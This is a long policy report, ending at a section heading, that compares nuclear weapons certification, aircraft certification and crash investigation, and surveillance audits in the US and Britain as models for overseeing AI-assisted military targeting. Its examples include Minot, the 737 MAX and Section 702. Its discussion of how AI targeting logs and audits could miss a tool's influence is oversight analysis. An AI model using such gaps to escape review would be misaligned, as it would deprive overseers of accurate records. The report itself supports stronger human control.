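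The last row describes part of the safety system in modern warheads. One of the switches that isolate the firing circuit opens only when it receives a unique pattern of electrical pulses that signals human intent. Designers are not allowed to store the pattern in the weapon, so a person has to enter it.

### Why an authorized order meets few checks

These controls are meant to stop accidents and unauthorized use, and they do little about a bad order from the president, who under the 2024 instruction is the "sole authority" for using nuclear weapons. He may consult the defence secretary and the generals, but he doesn't need their consent. Crews check that the order is genuine but have no procedure for checking whether it is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force took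 him off the course and later discharged him.

Senior officers have said they would refuse an illegal order. This may restrain a president who proposes an unprompted attack and has to discuss it with them. It is a much weaker restraint when missiles appear to be on their way and the president picks an option that military lawyers approved years earlier. The two-person rule prevents a service member from misusing a warhead alone, but no one else has to agree to a president's order to use one.

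A targeting audit would have the same gap if it only checked that the right commander had signed.

### How a nuclear unit earns and loses certification

A unit may handle nuclear weapons only while it is certified. As of 2008, inspectors visited units at least every 18 months, according to *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the record of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing. They checked maintenance, storage, security and the movement of weapons, and commanders used the results to certify the unit. A second type of inspection tested whether the unit could carry out its wartime mission.

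Under the current instruction, the services must certify people, procedures, equipment, facilities and software before any nuclear operation. Each service inspects its own units, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, another part of the Pentagon, oversees the inspectors. If a unit fails an inspection, its service must tell the responsible assistant secretary within 24 hours. The inspectors and their overseers are therefore outside the unit, but they all answer to the Secretary of Defense.

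### The flight from Minot

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew twelve cruise missiles about 1,400 miles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. Ground crews should have removed the warheads from all twelve, but six still had them, and the pilots didn't know.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the error to a change of plan. The missiles hung in groups of six on frames called pylons, and staff had replaced one scheduled pylon with another whose parts would expire sooner. They updated the movement plan but not the crews' daily paperwork, so a crew went to fetch the original pylon, which nobody had prepared.

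Four groups should then have checked what was inside the missiles: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the trailer, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew. None did so properly, and some staff didn't think that "verify" on their checklist meant going to look. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before any other work began, but to save time the second crew was already hitching up the trailer. Missiles without warheads had once been marked by signs on the pylons and orange cones around them, but by 2007 Minot used only a sheet of paper placed somewhere on the pylon. The Air Force had also dropped a form on which each crew signed for bomber weapons by serial number, though it kept the form for warheads on its long-range missiles.

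If four people each miss a loaded pylon one time in ten and work independently, all four will miss it one time in 10,000, but if the last three trust the first, all four will miss it one time in ten. On paper, the checks at Minot were independent, but in practice the later checkers had come to trust the first. A convoy crew at Barksdale finally found the warheads by following the checklist.

The weapons were unarmed, and the Air Force told senators that there had never been a risk of a nuclear explosion. But nobody noticed for about 36 hours that the warheads were missing, and the bomber stood on the flight line at Minot without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require.

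Minot had usually received favourable inspection reports. Major General Douglas Raaberg, who investigated the flight, examined inspections back to 1996 and found nothing that pointed to the failures behind it. According to a separate Air Force review, this was probably because units knew the date up to 18 months ahead, so commanders could put forward their best people and equipment. The Defense Science Board added that a test of wartime readiness sometimes involved preparing a single aircraft. When the reviewers asked unit leaders whether inspection results reflected a unit's real ability, they were almost evenly split.

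By February 2008 seven leaders had lost their posts, including a wing commander and two group commanders. The Air Force suspended the certification of 90 people, then restored it for many of them, and punished 13 people under military law. Raaberg estimated that about 25 people had failed in a duty. Minot's bomb wing lost its certification until it could pass a new inspection. Soon after regaining it, the wing failed the security part of another inspection. In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the Air Force's civilian head and its top general, after a second inquiry found that the service had shipped nuclear missile parts to Taiwan by mistake.

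The Defense Science Board called for signed custody forms at every handover and separate storage for missiles without warheads, and the Air Force tightened its custody rules. In 2009 the Air Force put its bombers and long-range missiles under a new Global Strike Command. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* complained that a task force appointed by Gates had drifted from fixing the problems to promoting nuclear weapons. General Larry Welch, who led the Defense Science Board's inquiry, warned senators that the department's corrections after earlier lapses hadn't lasted.

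### The missile crews who cheated

More inspection also has drawbacks. About three and a half years after Minot, the board found progress but recommended fewer inspections, Kristensen reported in *Defense Science Board*. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that officers at Malmstrom, a missile base in Montana, had been cheating on monthly tests on launch procedures. Investigators looking into drug use had found test answers on officers' phones. The number of officers implicated soon reached 92, almost half the base's launch crews.

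Malmstrom had failed an inspection in August 2013 because of how its guards handled an exercise, and it passed a second attempt that October. Neither inspection exposed the cheating. Commanders used test scores to judge skill and decide promotions, so officers believed they needed 100 percent, although the pass mark was 90. The crews' excellent scores came to reflect mainly who had the answers. The official investigation blamed the pressure for perfect scores as well as the officers.

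In March 2014 the Air Force removed nine commanders at the base, and the wing commander resigned. The Air Force also made the written tests pass-fail, so that nobody could gain from a perfect score. Its leaders said the cheating had never endangered the weapons, because crews also had to prove themselves in simulators. They were probably right about safety, but for years commanders had learned very little from the written tests.

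A targeting audit could go wrong in the same way. If the Pentagon promoted officers for complete strike files, staff would fill in some of those files after the strike.

### Commitments on AI and nuclear launch

The United States has made several promises to keep people in nuclear decisions as AI improves. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which is policy rather than law, committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Including "informing" matters because software that misread radar data could mislead a president who still made the final choice. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar pledge that year.

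Congress went a little further in December 2024, when it used that year's defence law to make it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The provision doesn't ban any particular system or set a penalty. The 2026 bills would partly change this by prohibiting AI from launching a nuclear weapon.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was short and not legally binding, and it did not cover the systems that inform the decision. Neither country can inspect the other's command software, so each has to trust the other to keep its promise. The agreement was still worth making because neither side gave up anything it is known to want.

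The 2024 instruction on nuclear safety and control doesn't mention AI, but it requires the services to certify software before nuclear operations. That requirement should cover an AI model from any company.

### What could work for AI-assisted targeting

The United States has roughly 3,700 nuclear warheads, seldom moves them and hasn't used one in war since 1945. By contrast, its forces carried out 13,000 airstrikes on Iran in 38 days. Nuclear-style checks would still be more feasible than the number of strikes suggests. If two people spent 45 minutes on each strike, the time Minot's first check should have taken, the work would total 19,500 hours, or about 43 people working daily 12-hour shifts throughout the 38 days. A launcher that appears and drives off within ten minutes would need a shorter check.

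A second person would help only if she looked at different evidence. At Minot everyone relied on the first crew, and an analyst, a lawyer and a commander who all read the same summary rely on it in much the same way. One of them would have to start from another source, such as a recent image or an ordinary online map.

Targeting software could also adopt part of the coded lock's design. To enforce a limit on the age of intelligence, it could block the transfer of a file to an aircraft until two named people had entered their own credentials and a recent confirmation of the site's use. Lemnitzer's worry would apply here too, so commanders would need an emergency override. The software should record each use of the override, because a unit that used it on every target would defeat the purpose of the lock.

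Certification might be the most useful practice to borrow, because it covers people and procedures as well as machines. A targeting staff that failed an inspection could lose access to its AI tools until it passed another. The Air Force could manage with one bomb wing decertified in peacetime, but a general would strongly resist any interruption to his targeting staff's work during a war.

The difference in attitude between nuclear and conventional work may be the biggest obstacle. An experienced B-52 commander told the Defense Science Board, "The nuclear mission is all about procedures; the conventional mission is about operational results." Crews at the time estimated that they spent only 5 to 20 percent of their time on nuclear work, and the board thought habits from conventional work had spread to it. Targeting staff do almost entirely conventional work.

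An auditor of strikes would have one advantage over nuclear inspectors like those at Minot, who mostly watch rehearsals for which a unit can choose its best crew. An auditor who picked 200 files at random from 13,000 strikes would see work already done by whoever was on shift.

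## Aircraft certification, flight recorders and crash investigation

Nuclear inspections cover a few military units, whereas every company that builds or flies airliners in the United States follows rules that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes. This system is a natural model for a law meant to cover every AI vendor, although it mostly doesn't cover the armed services, which certify their own aircraft.

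### How the FAA approves an airliner

A manufacturer needs a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. To get the type certificate, its engineers work out what could fail and how much harm each failure would do. If a failure could destroy the aircraft, they must show that it is expected to happen less than once in a billion flight hours and that no single fault can cause it.

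Nobody can prove this with test flights alone. It would take about three billion hours without a failure to be 95 percent confident, or 1,000 years for 1,000 jets that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Manufacturers therefore install backups and control how they develop the software. The usual software standard, DO-178C, has five levels:

| Level | Worst effect if the software fails | Objectives to meet |
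|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor, such as a change of route | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

At level A, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and people who didn't write the code must check much of the work. This method is poorly suited to large AI models, because engineers can't identify which learned weights implement a particular requirement.

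The level depends on how bad the engineers think a failure would be. That often depends on whether they expect the pilots to recover.

### What the recorders must keep

Airliners carry one recorder for flight data and another for sound in the cockpit. FAA rules require newer airliners to record at least 88 measurements, including airspeed, altitude and the position of the controls, and set how often the recorder must take each one. Since the list is the same for every manufacturer, investigators know which measurements to expect before they find the wreckage. The memory unit has to survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C.

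The rules for cockpit voice recorders had a gap that took years to close. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. The recorder kept only two hours of sound, and it had recorded over the approach before the airline's managers learned how serious the incident was. In 2018 the NTSB recommended that recorders keep 25 hours, citing 14 earlier cases of lost recordings, and by January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more cases.

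Congress ordered the change later that year, and the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) added it to the regulations in February. The 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more per aircraft. The delay shows a weakness of the NTSB, which can recommend a rule but can't impose one.

### Why crash investigators don't assign blame

The NTSB is separate from the FAA because the regulator's decisions may have contributed to a crash. It has five members, no more than three from one party, and it can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft. International rules say the only purpose of a crash investigation is to prevent another accident.

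The U.S. Code prohibits the use of any part of a board report on an accident in a civil action for damages. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2011) treats the investigators' factual report as a separate document, so the board's conclusions are kept out but the facts may still reach a jury. The two can be hard to separate in practice. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a judge excluded a board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that drew on it, despite the argument that facts are admissible.

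The rule is meant to encourage people to talk. A mechanic who fears that the report will decide a $50 million lawsuit may answer only through her lawyer, and investigators may never learn that her airline was short of the right tool. Under the rule, the FAA can still act against her licence on other evidence.

US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person. Candour probably helped, but so did better training, cockpit warnings and engines, and nobody can separate its effect from theirs.

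This arrangement burdens victims' families, who have to prove the cause again with their own experts. It also leaves punishment to regulators and prosecutors, who may not impose it. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted the only employee who stood trial, and a judge dismissed the case against the company in November 2025.

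### What Boeing left out about the 737 MAX

The FAA has long delegated certification work to manufacturers. It authorizes some Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf, although Boeing pays them. The FAA would struggle to do all the work itself. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a travel-blog post in favour of delegation, says the agency has about 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers.

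The Boeing 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of a jet the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down even when the plane was flying normally.

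Boeing expected pilots to handle such a failure. Insurance Journal (2020), summarizing an inspector general's timeline, reports that this assumption led Boeing to give the system a less critical safety rating, which avoided more complex assessments. But in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond in four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that at least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this test. It found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

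In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed, but didn't repeat its analysis of the effects of a failure. Within hours, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the request didn't know about the redesign. House investigators couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request. The FAA was also partly to blame, because its own flight-test staff knew that MCAS now worked over a wider range of conditions, according to Insurance Journal.

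Boeing had a strong financial reason to play down the change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million on that contract alone.

The House report, written by Democratic staff, harshly criticizes Boeing but acknowledges that not every failure to inform the FAA broke a rule. The Department of Transportation inspector general's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, goes further and finds that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, which allowed the FAA to approve a system it misunderstood.

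### Two crashes and what the recorders showed

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut electrical power to the tail controls, and they landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but did not record that the crew had cut the power. The next day, another crew took off in the same jet with the same sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the jet crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

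Divers found the flight data recorder within days. It showed that the left and right sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees and that the aircraft had repeatedly trimmed its own nose down. Within about ten days of the crash, Boeing and the FAA warned airlines about false sensor readings, but neither warning mentioned MCAS. That December the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

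On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. Its recorder later showed one sensor reading about 75 degrees while the other read about 15. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the crash, following China, the European Union and Canada. The recorder from the first crash had exposed the fault more than four months before the second, but the FAA didn't act firmly enough on it.

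The jet returned to service in late 2020 with software that compares both sensors and activates only once for each high reading. FAA (2022) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands among the problems in its summary of the review. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation, begun under a Republican chairman, concluded that during the retesting Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

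### The 2020 law and the return of Boeing's powers

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system can fail. They must also report later changes. A knowing violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The FAA must also approve each employee whom a company newly selects to act on the FAA's behalf.

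The disclosure rule closes the gap that kept MCAS hidden, but the penalty looks small. A single $1 million fine would have cost Boeing about as much as the discount on one Southwest jet. Congress has also relaxed part of the law. The law set a two-year deadline after which the FAA couldn't certify an airliner without a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings. The MAX lacks such a system, and Congress then exempted two later MAX models in exchange for other safety changes.

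The FAA began signing the airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX itself in 2019, and did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In September 2025 it let Boeing sign in alternate weeks. FAA (2026) reports that FAA and Boeing inspections produced comparable findings over eight months, and that Boeing resumed signing all certificates for both models on 20 July 2026. The FAA had renewed Boeing's wider authority in May 2025 for three years.

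Alternating the weeks was a sensible test, though Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing their results and may have taken extra care. It also checked only whether finished aircraft matched their approved design. Every MAX with the original MCAS could have passed, because the fault was in the design.

### Two inquiries into a military crash

When a US military aircraft crashes, the service usually holds one inquiry for safety and another for legal and public purposes. According to The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege*, safety reports exist only to prevent further accidents, and the Defense Department doesn't release them publicly or use them for discipline. Safety investigators can promise a witness confidentiality, so a pilot can admit she was tired or skipped a check. The Air Force's safety chief told Kirtland Air Force Base that this protection gives personnel confidence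 in the process.

The legal investigators work separately and publish their findings. The U.S. Code's *Treatment of reports of aircraft accident investigations* requires their report to give an opinion on the cause if the evidence is sufficient, but bars either side from using that opinion as evidence in a civil or criminal case arising from the accident. Even before the report is finished, the service must release unclassified factual material on request if it judges that doing so won't harm the investigation or national security.

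The separation was tested after Captain Richard Hoover was seriously injured ejecting from an Air Force jet with a failed engine. He sued the makers of the ejection equipment, who asked for the records of both inquiries. According to a Department of Justice brief, the Air Force released the completed legal record but withheld confidential parts of the safety report. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1984.

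Both inquiries normally stay inside the armed forces, but civilian investigators can examine military crews too. When an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB led the investigation.

A similar division between safety and legal inquiries could help after a mistaken strike like the one at Minab. Officers who had expected Maven to flag old intelligence might admit it more readily to a safety investigator than to a prosecutor. But confidentiality is harder to justify when the dead are foreign civilians and the strike may have been a war crime. The legal inquiry would need its own access to the logs and the power to question the same people again, so that a commander couldn't use the safety inquiry to hide the evidence.

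### What could apply to AI vendors

Boeing gave MCAS a lower hazard rating because it expected a pilot to correct any error. The Pentagon's exemption for targeting software is based on a similar expectation of the commander. Both safety arguments depend on a person who may have seconds to act and may not know how the system fails. Before giving the software a lower hazard rating, a certifier should measure how often trained officers catch planted errors at wartime speed. If they catch half, the rating should assume that half of the software's errors will go uncaught.

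Certifiers also need to check the task the software performs, because code can work as written and still cause a disaster. MCAS responded to a false reading roughly as its designers had specified. A ranking tool may have responded to the old label at Minab in much the same way.

AI vendors know their models far better than any government tester, so delegating some of the checking to them is probably unavoidable. Boeing's experience suggests that the employees who do this checking need protection from their own managers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of responding Boeing employees who acted for the FAA said they felt undue pressure. Military AI has a further conflict of interest, because the Defense Department would be both the regulator and the customer waiting for the product, whereas the FAA has no urgent need for the aircraft it certifies.

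Changes after approval are a bigger problem for AI than for aircraft. The MAX shows how much can go unnoticed in a "substantially similar variant", to use the Coons–Reed bill's term. The inspector general's office recommended that the FAA update its rule on changed aircraft to deal with new technology, and it still lists that recommendation as open. For a targeting tool, it would be safer to repeat the failure analysis whenever a vendor replaces the model or gives the software more influence over a strike, but not for trivial changes such as correcting the spelling in a menu.

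Flight recorders may be the easiest part of aviation regulation to copy. The 2026 bills call for "decision logic", whereas aviation rules list each measurement and require every manufacturer to store it. A law could do the same for targeting software and let the Pentagon update the list. It would also need a long retention period, because the Air Canada recording was lost while managers still thought the incident was minor.

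### Crashes are visible, but wrong targets may not be

When an airliner goes missing, everyone knows that something has failed. Relatives are waiting for the passengers, and crews flying the same model want to know whether they are in danger too. Two similar crashes in less than five months made MCAS impossible to ignore. Targeting errors are easier to miss, because a bomb leaves much the same crater whether it hits the right building or the wrong one, and the people who chose the target are unharmed.

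In the port town, the drone would film a burning vehicle, and an analyst would accept the word "destroyed". If it was an empty bus, perhaps nobody would ever report a mistake. The strike would look like a success, and the vendor might use it as an example when training the next version of the model. Mandatory recording wouldn't solve this, because nobody would have a reason to review the recording.

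Kelly's proposed incident repository would help only with errors that someone notices. A better precedent from aviation is the routine analysis of recorder data from ordinary flights, which can show that crews are landing too fast before any of them crashes. The US military already does this with its aircraft. Reviewers of strikes would also have to examine apparent successes. They would need new evidence of what was at the site, because the unit's own file might list the target only as a destroyed launcher.

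## Audits of secret surveillance in the United States and Britain

A person whose emails an intelligence agency wrongly reads will probably never find out, so reviewers of secret surveillance can't rely on complaints. They also have to work from classified files. Auditors of air strikes that looked successful would face the same two problems. The United States and Britain both let outsiders check their intelligence agencies' work, and both systems have missed serious breaches for years.

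### How the US government checks FBI searches

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a warrant for each target. ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, reported about 350,000 targets in 2025 (*Annual Statistical Transparency Report*, 2026). When a target exchanges emails with someone in Chicago, the agencies collect that person's messages too. The FBI receives data on only about 3 percent of the targets, but it can search that data for an American's name or phone number, and these searches have caused most of the program's problems.

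The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, made up of eleven federal judges, meets in secret. Each year the government sends the court the categories of intelligence it wants and its rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching data. The court approves the rules but not the individual targets. It sometimes refuses, as in February 2025, when it rejected a plan to use Section 702 against drug trafficking because the rules didn't protect Americans' data well enough. It approved an amended version seven weeks later.

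Under a 2024 law, an FBI agent searching for an American's data must have passed that year's training and must actively choose to include Section 702 data in the search. She must write down why the search is likely to find foreign intelligence, and a supervisor or lawyer must approve it before she runs it. The system records the search term. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division must audit every such search within 180 days.

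If the search broke the rules, the department reports it to the court and Congress. The FBI also immediately suspends the agent's access to the raw data, according to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet. Repeated mistakes bring harsher penalties, and supervisors can face consequences too.

The rules, log, checker and sanctions are all in place, which the Pentagon cannot show for its strikes. But the FBI is part of the Justice Department, so the agents and the lawyers who audit them all answer to the attorney general. The court is more independent, but it mostly learns about breaches from the government.

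### Search counts and error rates

*FBI Section 702 query violations*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, says the FBI made more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022. Agents looked up racial-justice protesters, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The court described these searches in an April 2022 opinion, which became public in May 2023.

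By then the FBI had changed its procedures. Starting in 2021, it excluded Section 702 data from searches by default and required agents to get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Its internal auditors later found that 96 percent of searches complied with the rules, up 14 percentage points from before the changes, according to HSToday. The 2024 law made many of these measures legal requirements and also required approval before every search for an American's data. The number of searches fell by about 95 percent between 2022 and 2024.

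| Twelve months to November | FBI searches for Americans' data |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The 2022 figure comes from *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a community news site's summary of official statistics, and the others come from ODNI.

The 2024 law also required an independent review, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), which found 98.6 percent compliance for the year to April 2025. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reported that the FBI no longer seemed to be making improper searches on the old scale, and that most remaining errors were clerical, such as typos. If the same rate held for all 7,413 searches in the latest count, about 100 broke the rules. The Inspector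 General also noted that compliance improved after FBI leaders allowed only lawyers to approve these searches.

Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, calls Section 702 the country's "most rigorously overseen" surveillance programme, according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026). He has a good case, based on the figures. But strict checks may also lead agents who fear discipline to avoid proper searches. In 2025 the FBI used nearly 800 search terms mainly to protect the person it was looking up, such as a possible target of foreign hackers.

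### Searches that nobody logged

Part of the fall in the table may come from searches that the FBI didn't count. Some software let analysts run a broad search and then filter the results for one American's messages. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarizes press reports about a secret court opinion of 17 March 2026 on these filters. The court reportedly held that filtering for one American was a search of that person, so it needed the same approval, written reason and record as any other search. The court ordered the government to rebuild the filters but approved another year of collection. The Justice Department appealed.

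Auditors miss unlogged searches, and the yearly count omits them, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out. These omissions also make the compliance rate look better than it is. For example, if the FBI had made another 7,000 searches through the filters without approval, true compliance would have been about 51 percent instead of 98.6 percent. Nobody has published the real number. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a civil-liberties group, told Congress in January that the total number of searches may be "much higher" than the official count (Goitein, 2026). The FBI now records the use of its filter, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

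Even the logged searches are hard to compare over time. The FBI counts each search term once, however often agents use it, but if one term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. The government first reported up to 3.4 million searches for 2021, more than half of them from one investigation into attempted hacking, and later began removing duplicates. ODNI says the number of searches "increased slightly" in 2025, although it rose by 34 percent.

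Critics also object to how slowly the public learns of problems. By law, the government had until 13 September to publish the March opinion or an unclassified summary. It had published neither by late October, when Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff accused it of hiding the ruling until Congress renewed the law. Eight days after the ruling, the government had claimed 98.9 percent compliance in a fact sheet that didn't mention it. The inspector general had also stopped short of declaring the FBI's problems "entirely in the past". The FBI's internal audit office was short of staff, and the bureau was merging it into another division.

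### The law and the privacy board in 2026

Section 702 has always had an expiry date. In April the House rejected a five-year renewal and an 18-month renewal, and Congress passed a stopgap instead (Los Angeles Times, *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30*, 2026). On 11 June the House voted down another short extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law lapsed the next day.

Collection has continued anyway. *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they expire, and that the court continues to oversee them. The current order is believed to run until 17 March 2027. Companies must still hand over data, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse.

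Some members of Congress want to renew Section 702 through the NDAA, the defence bill that also carries the human-control provisions for military AI. The senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee opposes the idea, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The bill is already in trouble for other reasons, and Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported in early December that some key lawmakers feared it might fail for the first time in decades.

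Because the surveillance law expires unless Congress renews it, Congress can demand reforms in exchange for renewal, as it did in 2024. It has no such power over Directive 3000.09. But an agency that needs votes for renewal also has a reason to publish its best figures and delay bad news.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with five seats, is supposed to give Congress and the public a more detached view. Its members can read classified files. In September 2023 they split three to two over Section 702, and the majority recommended that searches for Americans' data require the surveillance court's approval. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed all three members of that majority, which left the board with one member and no quorum. It still produced a report on Section 702 in 2026 that put the FBI's compliance at 98.5 percent. That figure is useful, but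 a one-member board can't publish a dissent, and the president has shown that he can remove members who recommend tighter rules.

### The British double lock

In Britain, judges review many surveillance decisions individually. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency that wants to tap a suspect's phone applies to a minister. MI5, the domestic security service, usually applies to the Home Secretary. If the minister approves the warrant, a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must also approve it before it takes effect, an arrangement known as the "double lock". The judge decides whether the minister could properly conclude that the tap was necessary and proportionate. If the judge refuses, the minister can appeal to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge in charge of the system.

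In an emergency, the minister can issue a warrant alone, but a Judicial Commissioner must review it within three working days. If the commissioner refuses to approve it, the tap must stop, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected.

The Commissioner's office also inspects surveillance after a warrant is approved. Its inspectors visit more than 600 public bodies, including intelligence agencies and police forces, to read files and question staff, and the Commissioner publishes a yearly report. Judges refuse very few warrants. This may be because agencies prepare careful applications, expecting a judge to read them, or because judges defer to ministers, and the refusal rate is consistent with both explanations.

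Britain does not apply the double lock to air strikes. In August 2015 a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria. MI5 would have needed a minister's warrant to tap Khan's phone, and today it would also need a judge's approval. Parliament's intelligence committee, which is cleared to read secrets, investigated the decision to kill him and said in 2017 that the government had refused to show it key papers that ministers had considered.

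### How MI5's failures came to light

The law lets MI5 keep intercepted material only under strict conditions. Ministers and judges approved its warrants on the understanding that MI5 was meeting those conditions, but in one part of its computer system, MI5 couldn't be sure who had access to the material, how many copies existed or whether staff had deleted them on time.

MI5 formally reported the risks to the Commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, in February 2019, years after senior staff had learned of them. Inspectors had visited MI5 regularly without finding the problem, but they confirmed it within weeks once they knew where to look. Fulford called MI5's handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful" and put the service under closer supervision.

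The public learned the details that June, when the government had to release documents in a lawsuit by the campaign group Liberty. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about the agencies, ruled that MI5 had broken the safeguards from late 2014 until April 2019. It also faulted the Home Office for not asking enough questions, but it did not cancel the warrants.

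The double lock failed here because the minister and the judge both relied on MI5's own description of its systems, much as the later crews at Minot relied on the first crew. The inspectors had a better chance of finding out how the systems really worked, but they would have needed to test the computers as well as read the paperwork.

### Approval before a strike or audit after it

A judge who reviews a phone tap in advance can prevent an unlawful one. An auditor who finds an unlawful tap later can at least order the agency to delete the recording, but nobody can undo a bombing. For this reason, advance approval looks more valuable for strikes than for surveillance.

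The pace of war makes outside approval of each strike harder, though less so for planned targets. The FBI made about 20 searches a day for Americans' data in the latest count, so judges could plausibly approve each one, as critics want. CSIS's *Section 702* gives the defenders' reply that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds. US forces struck about 500 targets a day in the first days of the Iran war, according to Stanley's sworn statement. Outside approvers could have reviewed many of those targets before the war began, but not a launcher that drives away in four minutes.

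President Obama said in a May 2013 speech that a special court to authorize lethal strikes would involve a third branch of government but raise serious constitutional questions about the powers of the president and the judges. Congress never created such a court. A judge would probably have approved the strike at Minab anyway, because the file described a naval facility.

Section 702 is a better model for fast decisions. An outside body could approve a command's targeting rules each year, including how recent the intelligence must be and which sources count as confirmation. Officers would then strike without seeking approval for each strike, and auditors would check individual decisions afterwards by a fixed deadline. In emergencies the rules don't cover, a commander could act first and justify the strike within three working days, as a British minister does with an urgent warrant. A unit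 that broke the rules could lose its targeting software, as a nuclear unit can lose its certification.

Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an anonymous opinion newsletter, argues that some form of application should still come before a strike, even if nobody outside the unit reads it beforehand. The example is the FBI's wiretaps on Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. Surveillance-court judges approved the applications despite 17 significant errors and omissions. Their approval did little to protect Page, but the Justice Department's inspector general could later find the errors because the process had required agents to swear to specific facts on paper. A targeting officer could likewise sign a few statements before a strike, such as "I confirmed the use of this yard from an image taken on 3 May."

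Auditors would also need to examine the software itself, with fuller access than the managed access that treaty inspectors get at chemical plants. In the port town, the targeting tool might log the sixty candidates it ranks but not the vehicles it shows when an analyst clicks a separate "similar vehicles nearby" button. If an analyst used that button to pick a second truck, an auditor who read only the log would conclude that a person had found the truck without the software's help.

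## Mandatory audits of private firms: company accounts, defence contractors and AI developers

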